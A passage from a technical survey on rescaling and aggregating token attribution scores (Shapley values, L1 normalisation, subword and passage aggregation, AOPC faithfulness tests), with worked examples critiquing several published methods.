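This would be harmless if, as they also assume, adding tokens to a coalition never lowered its value. Every marginal effect would then be zero or positive, and so would every Shapley and Banzhaf value, so signed-sum and L1 normalisation would give the same result.

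But their value function doesn't satisfy the assumption. It adds up the vectors of the tokens in the coalition, takes the length of the sum, and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged. Vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Suppose three tokens have vectors of 1, 1 and −1 along the same line. The first two together have a value of 2, and adding the third lowers it to 1. The Shapley values are 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33. If we add a fourth token with a vector of −1, the whole text has a value of zero, so the Shapley values add up to zero and the formula is undefined, even though each token alone has a value of 1.

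The paper's worked example doesn't reveal the problem, because all its values are positive and the paper skips the division. For the phrase "not good movie", the paper assigns a value to each coalition and estimates both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value of "good" at 0.711 from three sampled coalitions. It then puts 0.711 into the formula for Jᵢ as if this estimate were already normalised. The example's coalition values give exact Shapley values of 0.517 for "not", 0.767 for "good" and 0.517 for "movie", which add up to 1.8. The normalised value of "good" is therefore 0.43, and the Banzhaf values give nearly the same figure.

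The difference matters here because the model uses the sizes of the Jᵢ values as well as their order. In the first step of the example, where the pair terms are still zero, a value of 0.711 gives "good" an attention weight of 0.81, and 0.43 would give it 0.70. Normalised values average 1/n, which is less than 0.01 for the 128-token inputs in the experiments, but the formula doesn't divide the pair terms, so the division weakens a token's own importance relative to its interactions in longer texts. Bouchaffra and colleagues report accuracies for the whole model (86.6% and 79.0% on two sentence-pair datasets), so their results don't show whether the division helps.

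Dividing by the total is easier to justify in ordinary statistics. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) splits the fit of a regression model among its predictors and treats the normalised values as shares. Adding a predictor can't worsen the best possible fit to the same data, so no value is negative and each share lies between 0 and 1.

The same paper warns against dividing by the final score instead of the change from the baseline. For the first film review in the SHAP tutorial, this mistake would give shares that add up to only 53%.

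### The reasons that recent papers give

Some papers from 2025 and 2026 explain their choice of rule, usually in a sentence or two about differences in scale. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, use L1 normalisation for token attributions in five language models. They tested whether explanations show when a model answers from a supplied passage and when it answers from memory. They say they normalise because replacing a token with padding and measuring the change in the answer's logit can produce negative scores, and because the size of Integrated Gradients scores depends on the scale of the embeddings.

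The second reason is sound, although L2 normalisation or division by the largest absolute value would solve the same problem. The first reason supports using absolute values in the divisor, so that positive and negative scores don't cancel in the sum, but L1 normalisation doesn't remove negative scores.

Most of the paper's results would be the same without normalisation. They measure how highly an explanation ranks the tokens of the relevant passage and the exact answer token, and L1 normalisation never changes the order of tokens within an input. Only one group of measures uses the score values. It tests how well the five highest scores predict where the model's answer came from. Those scores come from inputs of different lengths, so the length effect on L1 shares can influence this test. The paper also finds that explanations become less accurate as passages get longer, and L1 normalisation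 can't be the cause where that finding is based on ranks.

Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants*, use L1 normalisation for neural networks that classify mathematical objects. They say that it removes arbitrary differences in scale between training runs, models and attribution methods while keeping the sign. They also add a small constant ε to the divisor:

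wᵢ = φᵢ / (Σ|φⱼ| + ε)

The constant ε prevents division by zero. A larger ε would also separate the pairs (0.4, 0.1) and (0.004, 0.001), which plain L1 normalisation makes identical. With ε = 0.05, they become (0.73, 0.18) and (0.07, 0.02). However, the result then depends on the unit of the score again, and the analyst has to justify the value of ε.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares explanation methods for image classifiers, takes absolute values and rescales them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. It does this because the methods produce numbers on very different scales, some signed and some not, and the tests are meant to measure where the importance lies in the image. For sentence A, the rule gives (1, 0.2, 0), so the token at −0.1 looks irrelevant only because it has the smallest effect. For sentence B, it gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6). The rule is suitable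 for showing where a model is sensitive, but not what supports its answer.

Another rule, the z-score, subtracts the sentence's average attribution from each token's and divides by the standard deviation. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) shortens chains of reasoning by removing unimportant tokens. It scores each token on how necessary and how sufficient it is, and converts both scores to z-scores within the chain before combining them, so that the one with the larger scale doesn't dominate.

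That is a good reason within one chain. Across texts, z-scores also depend on length, because the largest possible z-score among n tokens is √(n − 1), which is 1.4 for three tokens and 2.2 for six. The first token gets 1.28 in sentence A and 1.70 in sentence B, so this rule, like signed sum and mean normalisation, scores it higher in B. A token with no effect gets −0.81 on A's scale and −0.05 on B's, because the rule subtracts a different average for each sentence.

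### Studies that compare the rules

Few studies apply several rules to the same attributions and measure the difference. Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) did so in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, using CLIP models, which score how well a text matches an image. They used 18 pictures from a 1999 experiment in which people heard sentences such as "The boy will eat the cake". People tended to look at the cake as soon as they heard "eat", but not when they heard "move", because the picture contained several things the boy could move.

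Shankar and colleagues used an extension of Integrated Gradients to divide each matching score among pairs of text tokens and image patches. They then subtracted the average attribution of the other objects from that of the target object, such as the cake. The next table shows how much higher this difference was for verbs like "eat" than for verbs like "move" before the sentence named the object. An asterisk marks statistical significance (p < 0.05).

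| Rule | OpenAI ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, quickgelu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 0.226 | −0.834 | −0.152 | −4.42 |
| Clipping | 0.262* | 0.227* | 0.263* | 0.318* |
| Min-shift | 0.210* | 0.098 | 0.220* | 0.256* |
| Softmax | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001* | 0.002* |

The effect is significant in all four models under clipping, three under min-shift, two under softmax and none without rescaling. Whether the models appear to anticipate the object as people do therefore depends on the rule.

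Shankar and colleagues conclude that negative attributions are unreliable, or at least uninformative, for this task, but their comparison doesn't isolate that cause. They describe clipping as both discarding the negative values and rescaling the rest to add up to 1, so its advantage over unscaled values could come from either step. Min-shift keeps the information in the negative values and still works in three models, which suggests that the rescaling matters more. They didn't test L1 normalisation, which would have separated the two explanations because it rescales the values without discarding the negative ones.

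The paper's printed formula for min-shift only adds a constant to every object's attribution. That constant cancels when one subtracts the average of the other objects from the target, so the min-shift results should equal the unscaled ones. They differ, so the software must have done something beyond the formula. The unscaled and softmax rows are also inconsistent with each other. An average effect of −4.42 in the attributions would produce a large negative effect after softmax, but the table shows 0.002. Dividing by signed totals near zero could produce such large and erratic coefficients, though the paper doesn't describe this step.

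Shankar and colleagues also preferred clipping because it worked best on the same 18 pictures, so the p-values with clipping are probably too low. But the effect is positive in every model under all three rescaling rules, which is some evidence that clipping didn't create it.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, compared rules by how well the resulting weights predict something. They treated the languages in a model's training data as players and divided the reduction in the model's test loss on one target language among them. They rescaled these Shapley values with a rule related to softmax:

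wᵢ = exp(φᵢ − max φⱼ)

The most helpful language gets 1 and the others get less. Cao and colleagues then averaged the weights according to each language's share of the training data and used the result to predict the loss for other mixtures. They report lower prediction errors than with signed normalisation or with min–max normalisation, which rescales the values to run from 0 to 1:

| Target language | Error with min–max | Error with the exponential rule |
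|---|---|---|
| German | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| English | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| French | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| Spanish | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Japanese | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.035 | 0.009 |
| Chinese | 0.035 | 0.013 |

Min–max errors are between 1.5 and about 5 times as large as those from the exponential rule, probably because of the prediction formula, which multiplies a basic loss by the average weight raised to a negative power. Min–max gives the least helpful language a weight of zero, so the formula would predict an infinite loss for training on that language alone, even though its Shapley value was positive. The exponential rule suits this formula because it never gives a weight of zero, so the result doesn't show that exponential weights describe contributions more accurately in general.

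Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule breaks the null-player property, since a language that contributes nothing still gets a positive weight. The rule preserves the order of the attributions but not their ratios, although they say it preserves relative magnitudes. In sentence A, it turns attributions of 0.6 and 0.2, a ratio of 3 to 1, into weights of 1 and 0.67. The weights also depend on the unit of the loss. Measuring it in bits instead of natural logarithms would multiply every attribution by 1.44 and lower the second weight to 0.56.

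Dividing the value of each segment of an input by the segment's length can also matter. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compared explanations with and without this division, and found that it helped most when the segments had unequal lengths.

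## How are token scores combined into words, passages and corpora?

Most attribution methods for text assign scores to individual tokens, but people usually ask questions about larger units, such as which word made a review negative, which passage an answer came from, or which words affect a model's output in general. An analyst has to combine the token scores to answer these questions, and different ways of combining them can rank the same units differently.

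### From subwords to words

Language models split many words into pieces called subwords. Common words usually stay whole, while names, technical terms and rare words often become several tokens. The next table shows four ways to combine subword attributions, using invented values. The last column shows the attribution with the largest absolute value, with its original sign.

| Word | Attributions of its pieces | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Largest absolute value |
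|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | film 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| masterful | master 0.25, ful 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| unwatchable | un −0.40, watch 0.10, able −0.05 | −0.35 | −0.12 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

Only the sum preserves efficiency, with the three word scores adding up to 0.15, as the token attributions do. Summing tends to give words with many pieces larger scores in absolute value if the pieces' scores have the same sign.

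Taking the mean favours words that aren't split into several tokens. "Film" ranks above "masterful" because the weak ending "ful" lowers the average. If "masterful" were a single token with the same total effect, its score would be 0.30 instead of 0.15.

Taking the maximum gives a high score to a word with one strongly positive piece, even if the word's overall effect is negative. "Unwatchable" gets a positive score because of "watch", although the whole word lowered the sentence score. Taking the largest absolute value avoids this mistake but still ignores the other pieces.

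Estimation noise also inflates the maximum for words with many pieces. Suppose a word has no effect and each piece's score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The expected maximum is 0 for one piece, about 0.006 for two and about 0.010 for four. The sum has an expected value of zero for any number of pieces, but its standard deviation doubles from one piece to four.

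The choice of rule also matters when an analyst turns scores into yes-or-no labels. A word with three pieces at 0.04 each passes a cutoff of 0.10 if the analyst adds them, but fails under the mean or the maximum. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) compared word-level SHAP scores with labels for the words that make a prompt unsafe. On one dataset, SHAP reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 46%, against 70% for a model trained to predict the word labels. This gap is little evidence about how to combine subwords, because the labels came from GPT-4o-mini and may mark different words from the ones the classifier relied on, which are what SHAP describes.

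### Why a merged word can differ from the sum of its parts

An analyst can also treat each word as one player from the start. When "not very" became a single player, its value differed by 0.017 from the sum of its parts. The gap arises because the Shapley value splits each joint effect equally among the players involved. Suppose a group with joint effect d contains m pieces of one word and r tokens from outside it. Then:

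- as separate players, the pieces together get d × m / (m + r)
- as one merged player, the word gets d × 1 / (1 + r)

The two amounts are equal if the group has only one piece of the word (m = 1) or no outside tokens (r = 0). In "not very good", the only group that contains "not", "very" and an outside token is the full text, which has a joint effect of −0.1. The separate words together get two thirds of this effect and the merged player gets half, which accounts for the difference of 0.017.

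The gap can be much larger for subwords, which often mean little alone. Suppose a model splits "disappoints" into three tokens, and a hypothetical classifier scores "never disappoints" as 1 if all four tokens are present and 0 otherwise. Treating each token as a player gives each one 1/4, so "disappoints" totals 3/4 and "never" gets 1/4, whereas treating each word as a player gives each word 1/2. Even the sum depends on how the model splits words, and in this example the word with more tokens gets a larger share.

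Merging a word's tokens measures more directly how much the word mattered. It also saves computation by removing coalitions that contain only part of a word. A text with 18 tokens but 12 words has 262,144 token coalitions and only 4,096 word coalitions. The analyst can't calculate the merged values from the token values alone, because the token values don't show which effects were joint.

Computing Owen values with each word's tokens as a group gives a score for each word and each token. A word's score is its Shapley value when its tokens are merged into a single player, and the scores of its tokens add up to exactly that amount.

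### From segments back to single points

Sometimes an analyst has a score for a large unit but needs scores for its parts. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* addresses this problem for time series, such as motion sensor readings. Treating each segment as one player makes the Shapley calculation much faster, but the usual tests of explanations require a score for every point.

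The simplest way to score the points in a segment is to copy the segment's value φ_S to each of them. If the segment has |S| points, their scores then add up to |S| × φ_S instead of φ_S. Giving each point φ_S / |S| restores the correct total.

Take an invented series with two segments:

| Segment | Shapley value | Total after copying | Score per point after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10 points | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.05 |
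| B, 2 points | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

Copying ranks the points in A first, at 0.5 each, and dividing ranks those in B first. If all segments had the same length, dividing would reduce every score by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

This explains why the study found the correction most useful for uneven segments. It compared eight ways of dividing a series into segments, using five datasets and four classifiers. The correction made almost no difference for equal segments and helped most on recordings of eye movements and of the brightness of stars, where some methods produced very uneven segments.

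The tests suit the correction well because they replace the highest-ranked points first and measure how fast the prediction changes. A ranking therefore scores well when its top points have a large effect per point, which is roughly what dividing by length estimates. The equal scores within a segment are only a convention, though, so the 0.05 in segment A doesn't show that each of its ten points had the same effect. Similarly, if an analyst spreads a phrase's value evenly over its words, the equal scores don't show that each word had the same effect.

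### From tokens to passages

When a chatbot answers from several documents, a user may want to know which passage supports a name or a date in the answer. *TokenShapley* first scores each context token i for each response token t, then adds the scores twice:

φ(passage → response) = Σᵢ Σₜ φ(i → t)

Scoring a passage takes two sums. One adds the scores across the response tokens, or only across those the user asks about. Additivity justifies this because each response token has its own game. The other adds the scores across the passage's tokens. Like the sum over subwords, it preserves the total but may differ from the Shapley value the passage would get as a single player.

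Each game's score comes from a search through the stored context tokens. In the paper's experiments, a coalition scores 1 if the best match among its stored tokens is the same token as in the response, and 0 otherwise. Suppose only two stored tokens matter, and the best match is the wrong token while the second-best is the right one. The full set scores 0, as does the wrong token alone, but the right token alone scores 1. The Shapley values are therefore −0.5 for the wrong token and 0.5 for the right one. If both are in the same passage, their values add up to a passage score of zero.

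Adding irrelevant text to the context hardly dilutes these scores, because the paper's method gives nonzero values only to the ten closest matches for each response token. A longer response raises the maximum possible total, since each token can contribute up to 1.

TokenShapley was tested on QuoteSum, a dataset in which people marked key words in each answer and the passages they came from. It identified the right passage for 91% to 93% of the examples across three language models. It scored 9 to 16 points higher than a method that compares the model's internal vectors when the paper reran that method, but only about 2 points higher than that method's published results.

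A method can find the passage that matches the response without finding the one the model relied on. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* removed the highest-ranked part of the context and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. With Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the fall was 0.88 for the paper's version of TokenShapley and 41.66 for ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of removing random parts of the context. This test favours ContextCite because the method is fitted to the same kind of removal, but the gap is still too large to ignore for anyone who wants to know what changed the model's answer.

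### The 1/k rule

The same paper tried to use attribution scores to distinguish knowledge in the prompt's passages from knowledge the model had learned in training. For TokenShapley, it used the 1/k threshold described earlier, which compares each passage's share of the positive token scores with an equal share among the k passages.

If a passage meets this threshold, the paper labels it "in-context", meaning the model used the passage. Otherwise, the paper labels it "in-weights", meaning the content was already in the model's weights. The paper applies the same threshold to leave-one-out scores.

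If negative scores are set to zero before summing, they no longer offset positive ones. A passage with token values of −0.5 and 0.5 then gets 0.5 instead of zero, so a long passage with many small mixed effects can get a large share of the total.

The label also depends on k. In these invented cases, the token scores never change:

| Division of the context | Shares | Threshold | Passages labelled "in-context" |
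|---|---|---|---|
| P (score 3) and Q (score 2) | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.50 | P |
| P, Q and an irrelevant passage (score 0) | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.33 | P and Q |
| P in two halves (1.5 each) and Q | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.33 | Q |

Adding an irrelevant passage changes the label of Q from "in-weights" to "in-context". Splitting P in half reverses both labels, although the text and the token scores stay the same. A user who divides documents into paragraphs instead of pages can therefore reach the opposite conclusion about where an answer came from.

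The paper's benchmark has 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with six passages. Three come from documents the researchers had used to train the model further, and three from documents they had held back. TokenShapley with Llama 3 8B did best, labelling 52% of the passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Since k, the number of passages, was always six, the experiment doesn't test how it affects the rule.

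The scores for two of the paper's models separated the two kinds of passage no better than chance at any cutoff, so a better threshold would not have solved the problem. Part of the failure may come from the labels, which record where a passage came from, not whether the model used it. The benchmark counts a low score for a held-back passage as an error, even when the passage deserves that score because it doesn't help with the question.

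### Dividing credit between text and images

Models that accept images process them as patches, which become tokens alongside the text. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, measured how much such models rely on each kind of input. For every output token, they computed Shapley values for all text tokens and image patches, then combined them in four steps:

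1. Apply L1 normalisation to the values for each output token, because their sizes vary with the output probability and the baseline.
2. Average each input token's normalised values over all output tokens.
3. Add up the absolute averages separately for text and image.
4. Divide the text total by the sum of both totals to get the text share.

The order of the steps matters because positive and negative values can cancel in step 2. Suppose an input has one text token and one image patch, and the model writes two output tokens. The text token has normalised values of 0.5 and 0.5, and the patch has 0.5 and −0.5. The average is 0.5 for the text token and 0 for the patch, so the text share is 100%, although the patch received half of the absolute attribution for each output token. Taking absolute values before averaging would give a text share of 50%.

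The shares also depend on the number of patches. If a model can answer only when every text token and every patch is present, all of them get equal Shapley values. With 12 text tokens, the image would get 75% of the credit if it were split into 36 patches, but 50% if it were split into 12. Parcalabescu and Frank reduced this problem by using roughly as many patches as text tokens, which meant 36 patches for most of their examples.

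They tested four 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024 on 100 examples from each dataset. On questions about images, the text share was between 85% and 97%. It fell by 1 to 30 percentage points when the models explained their answers. The text includes the question, and a model is unlikely to answer correctly without it, so a high text share doesn't mean that the model could have answered without the image.

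Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, also found few image patches among the highest-ranked tokens, using newer models and other attribution methods. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs, but neither of two earlier methods ranked any image patch in its top ten. Yuan and colleagues regard such rankings as a fault of the attribution methods, and their own method, VTRACE, includes a correction.

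VTRACE first gives every token a non-negative score by tracing its influence through the model's reasoning. It then treats the whole image and the whole text as two players. Let D_I be the fall in the response's log-probability when padding replaces the image, D_T the fall when it replaces the text, and D_IT the fall when it replaces both. The two Shapley values are:

φ_I = ½ × (D_I + D_IT − D_T)

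φ_T = ½ × (D_T + D_IT − D_I)

The method multiplies every image score by one number, λ, chosen so that the image and text totals have the same ratio as the Shapley values φ_I and φ_T. For example, suppose D_I = 2, D_T = 6 and D_IT = 9, which gives φ_I = 2.5 and φ_T = 6.5. If the token scores add up to 1 for the image and 9 for the text, then λ = (2.5 / 6.5) × (9 / 1) = 3.46, and the image's share of the total rises from 10% to 28%.

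This rescaling needs only three extra runs of the model, and it doesn't change the order of tokens within the image or within the text. Because the image counts as a single player, the split between image and text doesn't depend on the number of patches, as it would if the patches' Shapley values were added up. Individual patches can still rank low if the image's share is spread over many of them. Yuan and colleagues skip the rescaling if the Shapley value of either the image or the text is zero or negative, because the weights would be meaningless.

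They tested the correction with Qwen3-VL-8B on visual reasoning questions. The insertion test restores the highest-ranked tokens first and measures how quickly the response's probability recovers, and the deletion test removes them first and measures how quickly it falls:

| Version of VTRACE, text and image ranked together | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
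| Complete | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without rescaling | 0.602 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect influence through the reasoning | 0.470 | 0.273 |

Rescaling helps a little, but far less than tracing indirect influence. Even this small gain may be partly due to the tests, because rescaling and the tests both use the probability of the same response after removing parts of the input.

### From sentences to a corpus

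To find the words a model relies on in general, analysts average each word's attributions over many sentences. The averages can reverse the ranking of two words, depending on whether the analyst normalises first. In this invented example, words x and y both appear in two sentences:

| | Sum of absolute attributions | Word x | Word y | L1 value of x | L1 value of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
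| Sentence 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Mean | | 0.455 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Word x has the higher raw mean, and word y has the higher L1 mean. The raw mean measures how much a word changed the score, on average, when it appeared. Nearly all of it comes from the first sentence, where the attributions are large. The L1 mean measures the word's average share of the attribution in a sentence. Both sentences count equally, so y's large share of the very small total in the second sentence puts it ahead. The same choice explains the difference between 50% and 99% in the earlier example of precision for preposition edits.

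A third option is to add up each word's attributions and divide by the total absolute attribution in both sentences, which is 3.1. This gives 0.29 for x and 0.21 for y. Each score is the word's share of all the attribution in the corpus. Every word has the same divisor, so the ranking always matches that of the summed raw attributions.

Errors in sentences with small attributions affect the L1 mean more than the raw mean. Suppose the true attribution of y in the second sentence is 0.03 instead of 0.06. Correcting it lowers y's raw mean only from 0.33 to 0.315, but lowers its L1 mean from 0.40 to 0.31, even though the divisor also shrinks from 0.1 to 0.07.

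Analysts also have to choose between a word's total attribution and its mean. If "the" has an attribution of 0.001 in each of 10,000 sentences and "masterpiece" has 0.5 in each of four, their totals are 10 and 2. "The" contributed more to scores across the corpus, but "masterpiece" had 500 times the effect each time it appeared.

Positive and negative attributions can also cancel when averaged across sentences. A word like "not" may raise the score by 0.3 in half of the sentences it appears in and lower it by 0.3 in the rest. Its mean attribution is then zero, the same as for a word the model ignores, but its mean absolute attribution is 0.3.

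## How can one test whether a normalisation is right?

Different ways of rescaling and combining attributions give different numbers for the same model and text, so analysts need to check the numbers against the model's behaviour. The usual check is to remove the tokens with the highest attributions and see how far the model's score falls. If the attributions are faithful, the score should fall a lot.

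DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed two tests of faithfulness in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models. Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted class's probability falls when the highest-scoring tokens are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those tokens are kept, so lower is better. DeYoung and colleagues said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question and did not claim that these were the best measures.

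Both results depend on how many tokens count as "top". The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, averages over several numbers instead. In its full form, the analyst removes tokens one at a time, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and averages the falls from the original score:

AOPC = (1/n) × Σₖ [ v(all tokens) − v(all tokens except the top k) ]

Here k runs from 1 to n. This is the comprehensiveness version. For sufficiency, the analyst removes the lowest-ranked tokens first, leaving only the top ones.

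The invented text "not very good" scored −0.3, so the classifier labels it "negative". The tests measure support for that label, so every score changes sign. The full text then has a support of 0.3, and the Shapley values become 0.733 for "not", −0.067 for "very" and −0.367 for "good".

| Removed so far | Text left | Support for "negative" | Fall from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | very good | −1.0 | 1.3 |
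| not, very | good | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| not, very, good | none | 0 | 0.3 |

The average fall is 0.9. Removing the words in the opposite order gives falls of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the sufficiency score is 0.17. Leave-one-out ranks "good" above "very", which changes both results:

| Method | Order of removal | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | not, very, good | 0.90 | 0.17 |
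| Leave-one-out | not, good, very | 0.63 | 0.10 |

Shapley values score best on the first test and leave-one-out scores best on the second. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations in opposite ways. It argues that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to show. Highlighted words, for example, could mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it.

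### Why dividing the attributions leaves the result unchanged

Removal tests use attributions only to rank tokens. Dividing every score by the same positive number preserves the ranking, so the test removes the same tokens first and the model receives the same shortened texts. In the example, "not" scores 0.63 under L1 normalisation and 0.89 under L2, but comprehensiveness is 0.9 in both cases. Min-shift and softmax also preserve the ranking, so comprehensiveness is again 0.9.

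Mean normalisation, when it takes absolute values first, ranks "good" above "very" and scores 0.63. The test result changes because taking absolute values removes the signs, not because of the division. If all the original weights are non-negative, removal tests can't distinguish L1, L2 and mean normalisation.

Shanklin and colleagues put eight faithfulness criteria into one mathematical form, and only one of them, infidelity, depends on the divisor used to normalise the attributions. Infidelity is the average squared gap between predicted and actual changes in the score. Six of the others use only the order of the tokens or the set of top tokens. The last, faithfulness correlation, removes random groups of tokens and correlates the drops in the score with the groups' total attributions. It uses the sizes of the attributions, but dividing them all by the same positive constant doesn't change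 the correlation.

Another test that responds to scale checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the score. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to satisfy this property pass trivially. Normalised weights fail unless their total happens to equal that change, so the test rejects almost every rescaling without showing which one makes tokens from different sentences comparable.

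Normalisation can affect a removal test if the analyst pools attributions from several inputs before removing anything. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, divides each recording's attributions by their largest absolute value, combines them into one map, and removes parts of every recording in the map's order. A different divisor would give some recordings more influence on the map and could change the order. Repeating the test with different divisors would show which one produces the best shared order, but not whether individual weights are comparable.

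In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) made the test depend on the size of each attribution. They randomly set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero, rather than removing whole tokens. In the comprehensiveness version, a token with a weight of 0.8 has about 80% of its numbers set to zero.

The weights must lie between 0 and 1, so the rescaling rule now matters. If 100 tokens have equal positive attributions, L1 normalisation removes about 1% of each token's numbers, while dividing by the largest value removes all of them. The second rule does more damage to the text, so a larger fall in the score would not show that it is more accurate.

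Zhao and Aletras measured how often each test rated a real explanation above a random one, using BERT-type classifiers on four datasets. The rate rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Without ties, random choice would give 0.5, so even the best test did little better than chance. Ties count as failures, and the tests treat any rise in the probability as no change, which could explain some of the low rates.

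### Why AOPC differs between models

The range of possible AOPC scores depends on the model and the text. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, noticed a version of this problem in a classifier that detects personal attacks. The classifier predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so for a harmless comment, highlighting nothing scored as perfectly sufficient but not comprehensive. They corrected for this by dividing comprehensiveness by the difference between the scores for the full text and the empty text, which is the same total that Shapley values distribute among the tokens.

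But this total isn't always the largest possible fall. In "not very good", removing all three words lowers the support by 0.3, but removing only "not" lowers it by 1.3. Carton and colleagues cap the ratio at 1.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, looked for the actual limits. They illustrate the problem with two models that add up four features, each worth the following amounts:

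| Model | Value of each feature | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Both models give a score of 1, and the attributions are exactly right for both. The second model still gets better results because it relies mostly on one feature, so removing that feature lowers the score quickly.

Interactions between features also change the range of possible scores. The range is 0.325 to 0.6 for a model that needs only one feature from each of two pairs, and 0.65 to 0.925 for a model that needs both features in each pair. The worst order for the second model therefore scores higher than the best order for the first.

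The normalised version places each score within its own range:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The paper's equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest. For "not very good", removing the words in each of the six possible orders gives scores between 0.1 and 0.9. The normalised comprehensiveness is therefore 1 for Shapley values and 0.67 for leave-one-out.

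To find the exact limits, Edin and colleagues try every order of removing the words, about 479 million for 12 words. This could take much less computation. The score at each step depends only on which words are missing, so the 4,096 coalition scores are enough to find the limits, and they would also give the exact Shapley values.

For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orders one token at a time and keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each step. They run it twice, once to find the upper limit and once to find the lower limit. With B = 5, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on an A100, a powerful graphics processor, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. News articles from the AG-News dataset needed B = 1,000.

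### How the rankings change

Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On short Yelp reviews, the average upper limit was about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for that RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

They then compared the rankings before and after normalisation, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

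| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

In most cases, rankings of models changed much more than rankings of methods. The lowest correlation, 0.25, is less dramatic than it looks because it comes from AG-News, which had only three models. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of three lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

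For a single model and text, normalisation can't change the ranking of the methods, because they all share the same limits. Their ranking by average score over many texts can still change, because normalisation gives more weight to texts with a narrow range. Edin and colleagues conclude that normalisation is necessary for comparing models but not for ranking methods within one model. This conclusion fits the Yelp and IMDB results better than the SNLI results.

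Eleven earlier studies compared raw AOPC between models, and Edin and colleagues say those studies' conclusions may need re-evaluation. However, normalisation didn't remove every difference between models. The best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suggest that the attribution methods' assumptions fit RoBERTa less well, but they didn't test this.

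Normalisation changed the results more on short texts than on long ones. Edin and colleagues' explanation is that a model uses only a few words in a long text, so most removals have no effect. A simple case shows how this would work. Suppose the score is 1, m words contribute equally to it, and the other words do nothing. The highest possible AOPC is then 1 − (m − 1)/(2n), where n is the number of words:

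| Words the model uses | Upper limit for 8 words | Upper limit for 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.985 |

The gap between the two models nearly disappears in the longer text. This happens only if both models' scores fall by the same amount when every word is missing. If one falls by 0.3 and the other by 0.8, adding irrelevant words won't make their limits equal.

### AOPC in later studies

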